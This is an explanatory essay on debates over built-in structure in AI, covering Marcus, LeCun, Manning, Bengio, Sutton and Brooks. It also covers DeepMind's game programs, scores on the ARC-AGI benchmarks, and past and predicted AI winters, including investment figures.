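ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid and a list of permitted actions, and has to find out by experiment what the actions do and what the goal is. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number people take on their first attempt. A score of 100 percent means finishing every level at least as efficiently as that human baseline.

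Scores on this test depend heavily on the software around the model. ARC Prize's standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. Another setup preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with that setup, at a cost of $19,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* had described a similar effect in GPT-5.6. The second setup is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago, but the standard one is better for comparing companies' models with one another.

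These games also bear on Pearl's argument, since a player can only learn what an action does by taking it. ARC Prize saw GPT-6 Astra write down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and use them to plan. Those rules are a causal model that no engineer built in. The games are an easy test of causal reasoning, though, because a player can experiment at any time and there is no hidden common cause like health, which affects both walking and sleep.

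### What a high score means

Chollet's own definition is a reason to treat these numbers with caution. ARC was meant to be impossible to practise for, but developers can invent thousands of similar puzzles and train on them, which is one of the ways he had warned that a system's skill could be raised without improving its ability to generalise. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* avoids this by training a small transformer from scratch on the puzzles alone. The 44 percent is for the public version of the test, and the same model managed only 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde considers ARC unsolved as a test of learning from little data.

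GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. If only experience within each game is counted, it learns more efficiently than people do. But Chollet's definition also counts earlier training, and GPT-6 Astra had an enormous amount of it.

Chollet speculated that a machine with human-level results on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He warned that this might "prove fully incorrect", and that nobody had established whether success on ARC predicted success at anything else. The first models to pass the original test lacked this general learning ability, as their much lower scores on ARC-AGI-2 showed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the worry that tests like this measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. *PotARCin* (2026) examines the narrower question of whether a model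 that produces the right grid on ARC-AGI-1 has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related problems.

ARC Prize openly makes a harder test whenever machines pass the last one, which can look like moving the goalposts. It describes the series as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and general AI. That gap is reasonable to measure, but failure on the newest version is then poor evidence that general AI is far off, as scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 percent to over 60 percent in six months.

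### Did deep learning do it alone?

When o3's performance jumped in December 2024, Chollet immediately called it a genuine breakthrough. He said the model could adapt to tasks it had not seen before, though he did not consider it general AI. He guessed that it used a network to guide a search through many possible lines of reasoning, much as AlphaGo searched through moves. If so, it was the kind of combination he had called for in 2017. But Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, described this line of models as just language models trained with reinforcement learning. On that account, the only search was in the text the network generated for its own use.

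The contest entries don't settle the matter. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program with no neural network that scores 13.33 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Combined with the network that won in 2025, it reached 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard, so explicit program search does add something. But the 2025 winner, which Case and Danger call purely neural, had scored 24 percent on its own, on a test designed to be hard for such systems.

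Chollet still thinks deep learning is not enough on its own. *The future of AI*, a chapter in the latest edition of his textbook (published by Manning), describes deep learning models as big curves fitted to data, which struggle with anything new, and has a section called "Scale isn't all you need". Chollet left Google in late 2024 and co-founded a company, Ndea, to combine deep learning with program search.

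Chollet put no date on general AI in his two essays of May 2017 or his 2019 paper. In 2025 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that he had cut his estimate from about ten years to about five, because models could now adapt to new problems instead of only repeating what they had memorised. That implies general AI around 2030, the year Hassabis also gives. But Chollet's standard is demanding. ARC Prize defines general AI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so a machine that could do most people's jobs would still fall short if it had needed far more practice than they did.

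## The debates over built-in structure and learning

The debates between 2017 and 2019 were about built-in structure, meaning the assumptions about the world that designers put into a system before it learns anything. Marcus, Pearl and Chollet thought that engineers would have to add something to deep networks by hand, while many deep learning researchers hoped that networks could learn whatever was missing. The two camps argued in New York, at Stanford, on Twitter and in Montreal, and Sutton and Brooks exchanged short essays on the subject.

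### What convolution builds in

Convolution, the design LeCun developed for recognising images, is the standard example of built-in structure. Suppose a network has to find cats' ears in a black-and-white photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, using a detector that covers 5 by 5 pixels. The detector needs 25 weights, one for each pixel it covers, and fits into the photograph in 96 × 96 = 9,216 positions. A network without convolution has to learn a separate detector for every position, which takes 230,400 weights. If all the ears in its training pictures were near the top, it will miss an ear at the bottom. The designer of a convolutional network assumes that an ear looks the same wherever it appears, so the network uses the same 25 weights in every position and needs far fewer training examples.

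The assumption is sometimes wrong. For instance, a group of stones at the edge of a Go board behaves differently from the same group in the middle. But every learner needs some assumptions, as Marcus's experiment with even numbers showed, so the argument was about how many to build in and how specific they should be. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) wrote cognition as a function, f(a, r, k, e), of innate algorithms, innate formats for representing the world, innate knowledge, and experience. He thought LeCun wanted the first three close to zero.

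### Marcus and LeCun in New York

Marcus and LeCun debated at New York University on 5 October 2017. The organiser, NYU's Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, summarised their positions in its announcement, *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?* LeCun held that general ways of learning from the environment would matter most. Marcus held that systems that relied on these would stay limited without much more innate machinery for particular kinds of problem.

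Marcus brought a list of ten things he thought AI would need, including ways of representing objects, places and paths, a grasp of cause and effect, and operations over variables (rules such as x = y + 2 that work for any value of y). According to Marcus, the philosopher David Chalmers, who was moderating, pressed LeCun about the list, and LeCun replied that none of the ten had to be innate.

One of the ten was the assumption behind convolution, LeCun's most famous work, which Marcus praised during the debate. In 1989 LeCun had written that a network generalises better with more built-in knowledge, and Marcus quoted this against him. The two positions are compatible if LeCun meant that convolution is useful but not necessary, as he argued at Stanford four months later.

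Marcus took much of his evidence from biology. Newborn babies can tell speech from closely matched artificial sounds, and a baby ibex can climb down a mountainside soon after birth. Evolution clearly builds a great deal into animals, and Marcus gave a good reason why it would: learning to climb a cliff by trial and error is likely to kill the ibex. But a computer program can fail millions of times and carry on, and engineers can copy a trained network, so the learning only has to happen once. The biology therefore shows that built-in structure can help, but is weaker evidence that machines need it. Marcus himself called that an open question.

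### What AlphaZero started with

DeepMind's board game programs became the test case. The original AlphaGo learned from human games before practising against itself. AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, used no human games, and in its paper, DeepMind described it as starting *tabula rasa*, or as a blank slate. AlphaZero followed in December and learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi with a single algorithm.

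All these programs use tree search to help choose their moves. As Quanta Magazine (2017) explains, the program considers its possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on, building a tree of possible games. A neural network guides the search toward promising branches and estimates who is winning. David Silver, the lead researcher, said in an online question session that October that the search greatly improves on the network's own choices. DeepMind then trained the network on the improved play so that it could guide the next search better.

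Marcus argued that DeepMind's Go programs did not start from a blank slate. DeepMind's programmers had supplied the rules, the layout of the board, the tree search and the convolutional layers. In AlphaGo Zero they had also used the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its reflections and rotations. DeepMind's earlier program for Atari games had no built-in rules or tree search. Marcus thought it plausible that this simpler program could not have mastered Go, and concluded that AlphaGo's success came partly from the extra structure. He saw AlphaZero as close to what he had been recommending, because it combined a neural network with an older symbolic technique.

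When Silver said AlphaZero started from nothing, he meant more narrowly that it had to learn for itself what a good position looks like. In MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019), he contrasted it with Stockfish, a leading chess program whose method of evaluating positions then came from people. But he agreed with Marcus that AlphaZero was narrow. He said that a person can cope when the rules of a game change, and that covering the full range of the human mind was "still a long way off".

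Some of the structure on Marcus's list also proved unnecessary. AlphaZero did not use the reflections and rotations, even for Go, and still beat AlphaGo Zero. *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (Botvinick, 2017), a DeepMind commentary from November 2017, had argued that AI needs internal models of the world but should learn them itself, with less detailed design by engineers. Two years later DeepMind did this for games with a program called MuZero.

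*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how MuZero works. One part of the network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers. A second part uses that list and a possible move to predict the next list and any points scored. A third part predicts which moves are good and who will win. The tree search uses these predictions to look ahead, so it doesn't need the rules. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

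*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) traces what DeepMind removed at each step:

| Program | Games | Human games to learn from | Hand-made features | Rules for the search | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaZero | Go, chess, shogi | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| MuZero | Go, chess, shogi, Atari | No | No | No | Yes |

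Marcus had predicted that a system able to play both board games and Atari would probably need more innate machinery than either of DeepMind's existing programs. MuZero played both without being given the rules. Atari games are full of objects, paths and obstacles, which were among the things Marcus wanted to build in, but MuZero's internal state did not have to represent them.

But MuZero still had convolution and tree search. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a version without search on Ms. Pac-Man, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Marcus was therefore right that "blank slate" was an exaggeration and that search mattered, but he was less accurate in predicting how much of the other built-in structure DeepMind could remove.

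### LeCun and Manning at Stanford

Christopher Manning, a Stanford professor who works on language, made a different case for structure. See (2018) moderated his discussion with LeCun on 2 February 2018 and wrote an account of it. Manning called structure a "necessary good" because it lets a system learn more from less data, while LeCun called it a "necessary evil" because any assumption is wrong for some of the data and may soon be out of date.

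Manning's main example was that language is recursive, since a clause can contain other clauses. He thought networks for language should be built the same way. He admitted that this had worked only sometimes, and he discussed a paper in which a network with surprisingly little structure produced the grammatical trees of sentences, a highly recursive task. His larger complaint was that huge datasets had "perverted the field". He said researchers could succeed with simple, wasteful systems that compared new cases with old ones, so they had little reason to build anything that learned efficiently.

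LeCun said the brain has no built-in convolution, yet learns to detect edges much as a convolutional network does. He claimed that an artificial network without built-in convolution would work just as well but take longer to train. He suggested that convolutional networks might be obsolete in ten years.

That deadline is February 2028, but there is already good evidence on the question. In 2020 Google researchers tested an image network that cuts a picture into patches and has almost no other built-in assumptions about position. It did slightly worse than convolutional networks after training on 1.3 million pictures, and slightly better after training on 300 million. In 2023 a DeepMind team found that convolutional networks could do as well if they had the same computing power. These results show that a network can work without convolution, as LeCun said, and that built-in structure reduces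 the data it needs, as Manning said.

The two professors agreed about much of what AI lacked, which according to See included memory, planning, knowledge of the world, multi-step reasoning, and the ability to transfer skills to new tasks. Both also wanted machines to learn without labels, and LeCun proposed having machines constantly predict "everything from everything". Manning thought that the right built-in structure would make this kind of learning possible, but LeCun thought that machines that learned this way would not need it.

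### From Twitter to Montreal

In November 2018 Marcus read an interview in which Bengio said he wanted to extend deep learning to reasoning, cause and effect, and exploring the world. Marcus tweeted his approval and pointed out he had said something similar in 2012. He expected a few retweets, according to his essay in Nautilus, but LeCun objected strongly, and Pearl, Dietterich and Jeff Dean, who ran AI at Google, joined in.

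In the middle of the quarrel, on 26 November, LeCun conceded that it was obvious "we are missing something", since deep learning existed and general AI did not. The interesting question, he wrote, was "precisely what" (The Next Web (2018)). He maintained only that deep learning would be part of the solution, which Marcus also thought. LeCun also mentioned that Facebook's program for the strategy game StarCraft was largely based on rules, with a little learning.

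Marcus and LeCun still disagreed about what the other part would be. Marcus wanted a hybrid of neural networks and rules that manipulate symbols. He pointed out that nearly all the world's software manipulates symbols, and that nobody would build a web browser by training a network on records of people's keystrokes. LeCun defined deep learning broadly, as learning by following gradients (the directions in which small changes reduce the error). Under that definition, a network that had learned to reason with symbols would still count as deep learning.

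Marcus also promised to eat his "proverbial hat", or give a large sum to charity, if someone showed him a deep network that could "invent math and astronomy". Claude has now found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it learned from centuries of human mathematics and Alpöge guided it. Taken literally, the challenge requires a machine to create two whole sciences, which no machine or single person has done.

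Marcus and Bengio debated in Montreal on 23 December 2019. Two weeks earlier, Bengio had set out his position in a conference talk, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (2019). The terms come from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. System 1 is fast and intuitive, like recognising a face, and System 2 is slow and deliberate, like planning a route. Bengio thought that deep learning had mostly dealt with System 1 but could be extended to System 2, mainly by using attention, which lets a network concentrate on a few elements at a time. As he explained in later slides, a network can learn where to attend through backpropagation, so engineers don't have to write the rules.

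In Synced's *AI Hasn’t Found Its Isaac Newton* (2019), Marcus had also used Kahneman's two systems to explain why AI needed symbols as well as networks. His best examples in December 2019 came from GPT-2, the leading language model of the time. When told that six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, it put the number of frogs at seventeen. It also continued a story about clothes left at the dry cleaner's by placing them "at my mom's house". In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) concluded that such a system lacks an internal model of the world that it can update as things change. He was sympathetic to Bengio's proposals but thought that "stronger medicine may be needed".

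Accounts conflict on how far the two men agreed. Smith (2020), in *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI*, reports that they found common ground on hybrid systems but differed over terminology and history. In his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, however, Marcus recalls that Bengio explicitly denied the need for symbol manipulation. Bengio and Marcus may have meant different things by "hybrid". The organisers' page, *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio*, lists several replies the two exchanged in the nine days after the debate, including Bengio's definition of deep learning and an essay by Marcus on terminology.

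The definitions mattered in the dispute over OpenAI's robot hand, which solved a Rubik's Cube in October 2019. According to *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, Marcus pointed out that a conventional algorithm had worked out the moves, while the neural network controlled the fingers. Others answered that with more training the network could also have learned the moves. Both claims could be true, since the critics were talking about what a network could learn, not how this robot worked.

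### Sutton's bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

On 13 March 2019, Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that 70 years of AI research showed that general methods using far more computing power win in the long run. Researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, he wrote, which always helps in the short term but eventually stops helping. In chess, deep search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of most researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

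Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computing power. He and Marcus could therefore agree on how AlphaZero worked but draw opposite lessons from it, because Marcus saw its tree search as innate machinery and Sutton saw it as a general method that would be useful almost anywhere. Sutton acknowledged that modern vision systems still used convolution. He objected to building in people's ideas about space, objects or other minds, which he thought were too complicated for anyone to write down.

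Brooks (2019) replied to Sutton six days later in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity had moved to designing each network, choosing how to train it and labelling the examples. He thought it pedantic to make a network learn what convolution already builds in. He also described a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make that mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in almost any light. Engineers could build this ability in or pay people to assemble enough examples, and Brooks counted both as putting in human knowledge.

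Brooks also objected to the resources that the new networks required. He wrote that only very large companies could afford to train many of them, and that some computer architects thought the doubling time for a single chip's computing power was lengthening from one year to twenty. A self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, whereas a brain runs on 20.

Sutton's argument depends heavily on how quickly computing power doubles. Suppose expert knowledge helps a program as much as ten times the computing power. If the computing power a laboratory can afford doubles every year, a program without that knowledge catches up in 3.3 years, but if doubling takes twenty years, catching up takes 66. If the program with expert knowledge gains just as much from faster computers, the other program never catches up. That is roughly why convolution lasted so long while most hand-made rules for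 vision did not. The first reader to comment on Brooks's post said that both men were right, and that the trick was to build in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out correct ones.

Companies made up for slower improvement in chips by buying enormous numbers of them. Sutton was therefore right that much more computing power would become available, though much of the increase came from higher spending rather than the cheaper hardware he had expected. Brooks was right that the best systems would be too expensive for universities. He also called this an unsustainable way to make progress, but it continued to produce progress over the following seven years.

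Chess supports Sutton's argument less neatly than he suggested. Breunig (2025), in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, objects that Stockfish has been the top program since 2020 and isn't a general method. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network to judge positions, and in 2023 they removed the hand-written rules it had replaced. But they designed the network specifically for chess and for speed on ordinary computers. Silver made a bolder prediction than Sutton. According to *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength*, he expected AlphaZero with more computing power to beat its earlier self 100–0, and the result to repeat every few years for the rest of his life. In chess that looks doubtful, because the best programs usually draw with each other.

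Marcus made a more important objection, that Sutton's examples came from closed domains such as games and speech recognition, while common sense is open-ended. He doubted that any amount of practice at a game would prepare a machine to improvise an air filter for a damaged spacecraft, as the Apollo 13 engineers had to do. In 2020 this was a good reason to doubt that Sutton's lesson would extend to language.

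### What the disagreement implied about dates

Researchers' views on built-in structure were a poor guide to when they expected human-level AI. Marcus wanted a lot of structure and LeCun very little, but both thought human-level AI would take decades. Sutton wanted even less structure than LeCun and was more open to an early date, while Brooks, who disagreed with Sutton, thought it would take well over a century.

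Both camps thought pieces were missing and largely agreed on which abilities machines lacked. This agreement didn't show that general AI was far off, because one invention may supply several missing abilities. That is roughly what happened with the list from Stanford. Training large networks to predict text gave them broad knowledge of the world, some ability to reason in steps and a great deal of skill at new tasks, without a separate mechanism for each.

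The dispute affected forecasting. If Sutton was right, forecasters could learn something about future progress from how much computing power companies planned to buy, whereas Marcus's view implied that progress depended on discoveries nobody could schedule. Marcus told Synced in early 2019 that AI might not have found its Isaac Newton yet, and that he expected no huge advances that year.

### Language models as a test

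Language models are the best available test of whether built-in structure is needed, because language was the open-ended domain where advocates of structure expected it to be necessary. The transformer has very little built-in knowledge of language, and nobody specifies nouns, verbs or clauses. Engineers split text into fragments and mark their order, and the network learns which earlier fragments to use when it predicts the next one. Engineers use much the same design for pictures, sound and proteins.

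Some of the best evidence that such networks can learn structure without having it built in comes from Manning. In 2019 he and his student John Hewitt examined BERT, a Google language model that had learned mainly by filling in missing words. They found they could approximately recover the grammatical trees of sentences from the network's internal numbers. The network had learned some of the recursive structure that Manning had wanted to design into it. Later models also easily answer questions like the ones about the frogs and the dry cleaner's, although no one built a model of the world into them.

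This is a clear success for LeCun's general view and for Sutton's, with two reservations. Language models learn from far more text than any child hears, so Manning's argument that structure saves data still stands. Structure could matter more for robots, which can't download centuries of experience. And as Pearl acknowledged, the people who wrote all that text already understood a good deal about cause and effect. Brooks could call this another case of human knowledge entering the system indirectly, but the writers had already done the work for their own reasons, so an AI company didn't have to pay experts to write it down again as rules.

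Research on protein folding followed a similar course. DeepMind (2017) had hoped that techniques like AlphaGo Zero's would help predict how proteins fold. Its successful 2020 system, AlphaFold 2, relied partly on representations designed specifically for molecules, which Marcus cited as a victory for innate structure. For AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, the designers dropped one of the main built-in assumptions, that rotating a molecule makes no difference, because the network could learn this from examples. Built-in structure made the first breakthrough easier, and more training later replaced some of it, much as Sutton had described.

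### Tools, search and checkers

Systems of 2025 and 2026 add software around the network that lets language models run programs, search through many attempts at a problem and submit proofs to checkers such as Lean. Marcus can fairly call these systems hybrids. But in his 2022 essay, he separated how a system works from how it came to work that way. He wrote that symbol manipulation could of course be learned, though he still thought it might have to be innate. When a language model writes a Python program to multiply two large numbers, the combined system uses symbols, but nobody built the skill of writing the program into the network. By Marcus's own distinction, the system is a hybrid and much of it is learned.

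Lean's role in mathematics is like that of the game rules in AlphaZero. People wrote it, and it checks without error whether a step is allowed. A company can therefore train a model on the model's own attempts at proofs, as DeepMind trained AlphaZero on its own games, and use computing power in the way Sutton recommended. The proofs of 2026 fit both views because they needed a symbolic system that people designed as well as a general learner and a huge amount of computing.

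Brooks's point about ingenuity has held up well here. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when the software around it preserved its reasoning between moves. People had moved some of the design work from the network to that software. But the same model and software can be used for many tasks, which was much less true of the networks Brooks described in 2019.

The participants have since changed their positions in different ways. In 2022 LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that everyone in deep learning agreed that human-like AI needs symbol manipulation, and argued that machines could learn it. LeCun also proposed a design with six built-in modules, one of which has a hard-wired measure of discomfort. Marcus called this a monumental concession and asked why LeCun would build in so much but not symbols. LeCun is now trying to build machines that learn a model of the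 world, while Marcus still wants hybrids with more knowledge built in. Bengio now focuses mainly on the dangers of AI. In 2025 Sutton told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that language models are partly a way of building in human knowledge, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

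## Forecasts of an AI winter

Several doubters expected an AI winter, a sharp fall in interest in AI and funding for it, before researchers agreed on what deep learning lacked.

### The two earlier winters

Wikipedia's *AI winter* traces the term to a public debate at the 1984 annual meeting of the AAAI, the association whose fellows Etzioni later polled. The term, coined by analogy with nuclear winter, described a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press, and then funders cut their budgets.

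The first AI winter lasted for much of the 1970s, but funding cuts began earlier. In 1966 a committee advising the US government concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and the government stopped funding the research. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* adds that in 1969 Congress told DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, to fund only work with a direct military use. Some researchers kept their grants by calling their work something else, such as "informatics" or "machine learning". British agencies also cut funding after James Lighthill's 1973 report on the field's lack of progress.

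The second winter ran from the late 1980s into the 1990s. AI programs of the time mostly ran on Lisp machines, which were expensive specialised workstations, and cheap desktop computers destroyed the market for them.

A forecast of an AI winter can mean that funding will fall, that interest will fall, or that research progress will stall. In the earlier winters all three happened at roughly the same time, but they don't have to, so each needs a separate score.

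### Piekniewski's evidence

In his post of 28 May 2018, which VentureBeat (2018) republished, Piekniewski gave three kinds of evidence that a winter was on its way.

He began with prominent researchers, who he thought had gone quiet. By his count, Ng had posted 0.80 tweets a day in 2016, 0.67 in 2017 and 0.26 in 2018 up to 24 May. He also noted that LeCun had stopped running Facebook's AI research to become the company's chief AI scientist, and that well-known researchers were visiting officials in Canada and France. He took this as a hint that companies were losing interest, though he admitted he was reading "body language".

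The decline in Ng's tweeting was Piekniewski's weakest evidence. Ng posted about 38 tweets in 144 days of 2018, compared with about 96 at his 2017 rate. That is a difference of about 58 tweets from one person, who was busy starting companies. Piekniewski's own figures also include an earlier lull in 2015, when Ng posted only 0.32 tweets a day, the year before AlphaGo's success.

Piekniewski's argument about computing power was better. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, had about 60 million weights. He supposed that by 2018 there were models a thousand times larger, and asked whether they were a thousand times as capable, or even a hundred. Citing an OpenAI chart, he argued that image networks had stopped improving much at about 100 times AlexNet's computing power. Programs such as AlphaGo Zero used far more, but they used much of it to generate games to learn from.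 He concluded that extra computing power helped little without at least ten times as much data, which in practice engineers could get only from simulated games.

That was a reasonable reading of the record on labelled photographs, but Piekniewski left out text. Two weeks after his post, OpenAI published its first GPT model, which learned by predicting the next word and so could use almost anything people had written. By 2020 GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, nearly 3,000 times as many as AlexNet, and it could do things that smaller models couldn't. Piekniewski was right that nobody could get those abilities by enlarging AlexNet itself, since GPT-3 was a transformer, but he was wrong about where the data would come from.

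He called self-driving cars "by far the biggest blow". Cars using Nvidia's system could not go ten miles without a human taking over, according to the previous year's reports to California's vehicle regulator. Tesla had promised that a car would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, but none had. Musk explained in February 2018 that engineers could have managed the trip only with code specialised for that one route. In March, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators found that its software had spent several seconds classifying the obstacle ahead when it should have been avoiding it. Their later report said that the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

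### What could have refuted him?

Within a week or so, critics had pointed out that AI was still booming. Piekniewski answered that hype is a "lagging indicator", meaning it changes only after the thing it reflects has changed. He argued that before a market crash, shareholders talk up their shares to find buyers, and nobody announces a crisis until the buyers have gone. He repeated this in October 2018. In *AI winter*, an update to the original post, Piekniewski (2018) noted that the field's main conference had sold out within minutes and said that this didn't contradict anything he had written.

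He may have been right about how bubbles end. But people would be very enthusiastic both a year before a crash and in the middle of a boom with ten years left, so their enthusiasm can't help anyone tell which is happening.

Piekniewski set no deadline, but his June post named two signs that people could check before any crash. He predicted that each death caused by a self-driving car would halve the number of venture capitalists likely to invest in AI. He also expected seed financing, the first money that investors put into a start-up, to dry up long before the winter became official. Neither happened. In 2018, the year of the Uber death, venture funds put $9.3 billion into AI start-ups, over 70 percent more than in 2017, according to figures in *AI Winter Sets In*. These figures measure money, not the number of investors, but such an increase is hard to reconcile with a halving.

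The claim that another AI winter would come at some point had little risk of being wrong. By 2018, AI research had been going for about 62 years and had been through two winters, or one every 31 years. If winters begin at random at that rate, someone who knew nothing about deep learning would have given a 24 percent chance of a new one by December 2026 and an 86 percent chance of one within 60 years. The claim that a winter was "well on its way" has to mean that one was more likely to come soon than this rate implies.

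Grunewald (2023), in *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, defined a winter as a fall of at least 50 percent in yearly global investment in AI, and gave it a 5 percent chance of happening by 2030. He was responding to William Eden, who had predicted a winter because he thought AI was too unreliable, wouldn't get much better and might not make enough money.

### Piekniewski's later updates

Piekniewski repeatedly revisited his forecast. In his October 2018 update, he reported that Uber had slowed its self-driving programme and that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, was missing its targets. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had trouble with left turns and with merging onto motorways. Rethink Robotics, Brooks's company, had closed.

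By May 2019 Piekniewski was writing that "the AI bubble is bursting". In *AI circus, mid 2019 update* (2019) he cited the closure of two home-robot makers, Jibo and Anki, and a cut in AI funding by Ontario's government, which he called the first serious frostbite of the winter. He also called OpenAI "a total scam". An audience had laughed when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had no idea how it would make money and planned to build a generally intelligent system and ask it how.

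These posts contain both very good and very bad forecasts. Musk had said that Tesla would have a million autonomous taxis in 2020, and Piekniewski put the chances at zero. In *AI update, late 2019* (2019), he predicted no fully autonomous Teslas in 2020 and probably none until after 2023, with nothing "really usable" by 2025. He was right about 2020 to 2023, and DSHR (2026) quotes a Tesla filing from February 2026 showing that Tesla's California service still needed a licensed driver at the wheel.

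But he also dismissed GPT-2 in the same two posts. In May he couldn't see how anyone would use it "for anything beyond amusement", and in November he called it a "gibberish manufacturing machine". GPT-2 did produce a lot of gibberish, but it was also the direct predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, which brought in the largest wave of AI investment so far.

The November post also extended his argument about cost. Computing power for the largest projects was growing about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold since 2015, while accuracy on ImageNet had barely improved. Chips were no longer becoming efficient enough to offset this growth, so he expected electricity bills to end the boom soon, but companies chose to pay them.

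In *DeflAition* (2020) he expected the economic downturn from Covid-19 to have a huge impact on AI. In *Ai mid 2021. Self driving car meets reality* (2021) he conceded that the collapse had "taken longer than I anticipated", but he was still convinced that it would come. The later post also explains most clearly how he expected it to happen: the dream of self-driving cars would end abruptly, and that would finish off the excitement about deep learning.

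### Other signs of a slowdown

Better-known people also thought progress was slowing. On 18 December 2017 Chollet wrote that deep learning had entered "diminishing returns territory" on most of the problems it had transformed, including vision and speech. Marcus quoted the remark at the start of his paper two weeks later. In 2018 Chollet added that progress was the slowest in five years, even though about a hundred times as many people were working on deep learning as in 2014.

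Chollet's remarks are compatible with everything that followed. A network that already recognises most photographs has little room to improve at that task, and he said nothing about funding. His second remark describes a field with far more people in it, which is the opposite of a winter. But he was probably wrong about the rate of progress in 2018, because researchers first showed that year how much a network could learn about language from unlabelled text.

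Jérôme Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, was worried about the cost of computing. He told a conference in July 2019 that the computing needed for the best systems had grown tenfold a year since 2012. "You cannot keep pace with 10 times a year," he said, and he thought Facebook and Google were already reaching the most they could afford for one experiment (VentureBeat (2019)). In December he told Wired that the field would soon "hit the wall", a remark that Mic's *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down* and articles in other outlets repeated.

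His arithmetic was correct. After seven years of tenfold annual growth at constant prices, an experiment that cost $1 million in 2019 would cost $10 trillion. Growth did slow, as he said it would, to roughly four or five times a year by Epoch AI's estimate. But companies proved willing to spend far more on one training run than he imagined in 2019, so the limit he thought they were reaching was still far off. Analytics India Magazine's *Facebook’s AI Head Is Wrong. No, We Will NOT Hit The Wall* reached the right conclusion, but its argument that researchers had overcome supposed limits before was weak, because the same could have been said of fusion power.

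In *The emerging disconnect between business and academic interests in A.I*, Kahn (2019) reported that several speakers at that December's NeurIPS, the field's main conference, lamented that deep learning couldn't learn new tasks from a handful of examples or use common sense. Researchers told him the field was "stumbling in the dark" on these problems, though a minority, including Bengio, were more hopeful. Kahn suggested that the enormous models of the day might come to look like "a weird, brief eddy" in AI's development. He also reported a record attendance of more than 13,000.

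Ng left the same meeting excited about self-supervised learning, the learning by prediction that LeCun favoured (*NeurIPS Grows Up* (2019)). Over the next few years, his excitement proved better founded than the forecasts of a winter.

Newspapers and magazines also turned pessimistic, much as Brooks had predicted in January 2018. Mind Matters collected headlines such as "Self-driving cars: Hype-filled decade ends on sobering note". According to Bayesian Investor's *Another AI Winter* (2019), Robin Hanson, who estimated that human-level AI would take centuries, suggested that the boom was not very different from earlier ones.

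### The case against a winter

Ng's newsletter listed events that might bring on an AI winter, including poor earnings at the big AI companies and ethical scandals. But it also pointed out that AI was already earning revenue and that research depended less than ever on governments and other institutions. In 1973, by contrast, a few officials could deprive the field of funding by changing their minds.

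Piekniewski had already replied to the point about revenue. He wrote in June 2018 that what people had invested in AI and the return they expected mattered more than how much money it was making. If the results fell short of those expectations, there would be a winter, "Period." He has a good point, because investors can lose a fortune on a technology that works, as they did with railways and the internet, which both kept growing. But his argument also depended on investors counting mainly on self-driving cars, which he called the "focal point" of investment and the application least likely to succeed.

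### Money, research and results since 2018

No single series of figures covers investment in AI from 2017 to 2026, and the amounts below measure different things.

| Measure | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Venture funding for AI start-ups | 2017 | at most $5.5 billion |
| | 2018 | $9.3 billion |
| Worldwide corporate investment, including takeovers | 2021 | about $360 billion |
| | 2022 | about $250 billion |
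| | 2023 | about $200 billion |
| | 2024 | about $250 billion |
| Worldwide spending on AI, including chips, phones and data centres (forecast) | 2025 | nearly $1.5 trillion |
| | 2026 | over $2 trillion |

*We’re not in an ‘AI winter’* (Goldman, 2025) reports the corporate figures from Stanford University's yearly AI Index and the spending forecasts from the research firm Gartner.

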